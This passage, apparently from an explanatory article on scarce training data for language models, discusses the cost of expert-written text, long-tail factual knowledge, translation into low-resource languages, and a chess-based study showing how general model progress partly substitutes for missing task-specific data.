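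Text written by experts is far too expensive to replace web text. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies, said in 2025 that it paid them an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, experts writing 500 words an hour would take 1.5 billion hours to produce a trillion tokens, at a cost of about $130 billion. Developers get better value by paying experts to write problems and marking criteria, which a model can use thousands of times.

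### Where text is still scarce

Most of these substitutes work best in English, code and mathematics. Rare facts are harder to supply. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each question in a quiz dataset. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten relevant documents and over 55% with 10,000. Rewriting can turn ten documents into a thousand, but if those ten are missing from the crawl, someone has to find or write them.

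Developers can translate text into languages that have little usable text of their own, such as Arabic. Jiayi Wang and colleagues (2025) translated a collection of English educational text into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model matched or beat well-known multilingual models of similar size on reasoning tests in languages other than English, with about a tenth of the training data. But translated American web pages contain little about Moroccan law or Egyptian slang, and training a good translation model itself requires text in the target language.

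General progress can make up for some of the missing text. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models to predict chess moves but withheld the training signal for some or all positions in which the player was in check. The models still read those moves as part of the game. For a given level of general ability, the odds that a model escapes check legally followed a simple rule:

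odds = f × (odds with full training) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

where f is the share of the training signal that remained. Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 9 (a 90% chance) and one with no such training has odds of 1 (50%). A model that kept 30% would have odds of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, or a 77% chance.

As models improved at chess in general, those trained without examples of this skill fell further behind those trained with them. The rest of the training data was at first worth about 15% as much as the skill's own examples, but later only 1.4%. A language or subject with little text could fall behind in the same way, even while models get better at it.

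The same models needed very little data to catch up, though. When the team added the missing examples back, the best models with no training on the skill reached the target level with under 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps to restart training. A 7-billion-parameter model caught up in the programming language Rust in a similar way after the team had filtered most of the Rust out of its training text. The team already had the missing examples, which a developer working on a language with few writers may not. But such a developer should need fewer examples as general models improve.
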